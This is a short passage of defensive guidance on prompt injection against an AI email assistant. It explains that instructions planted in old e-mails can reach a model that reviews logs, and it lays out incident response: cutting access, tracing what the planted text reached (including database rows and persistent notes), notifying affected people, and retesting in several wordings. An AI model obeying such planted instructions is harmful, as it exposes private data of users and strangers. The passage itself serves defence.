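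Logs need protection because they contain private mail and text from strangers. If a model reads the logs to look for anomalies, an instruction planted in an old e-mail can reach that model too, so its only tool should be one that raises an alert.

When an attack succeeds, the company should first cut off the assistant's access and preserve the logs. It can then trace what the planted text reached, including database rows and any notes the assistant keeps between sessions, and tell the people whose data leaked. Before switching the assistant back on, the testers should add the attack to the regular test in several wordings, because a fix may block only the original message.
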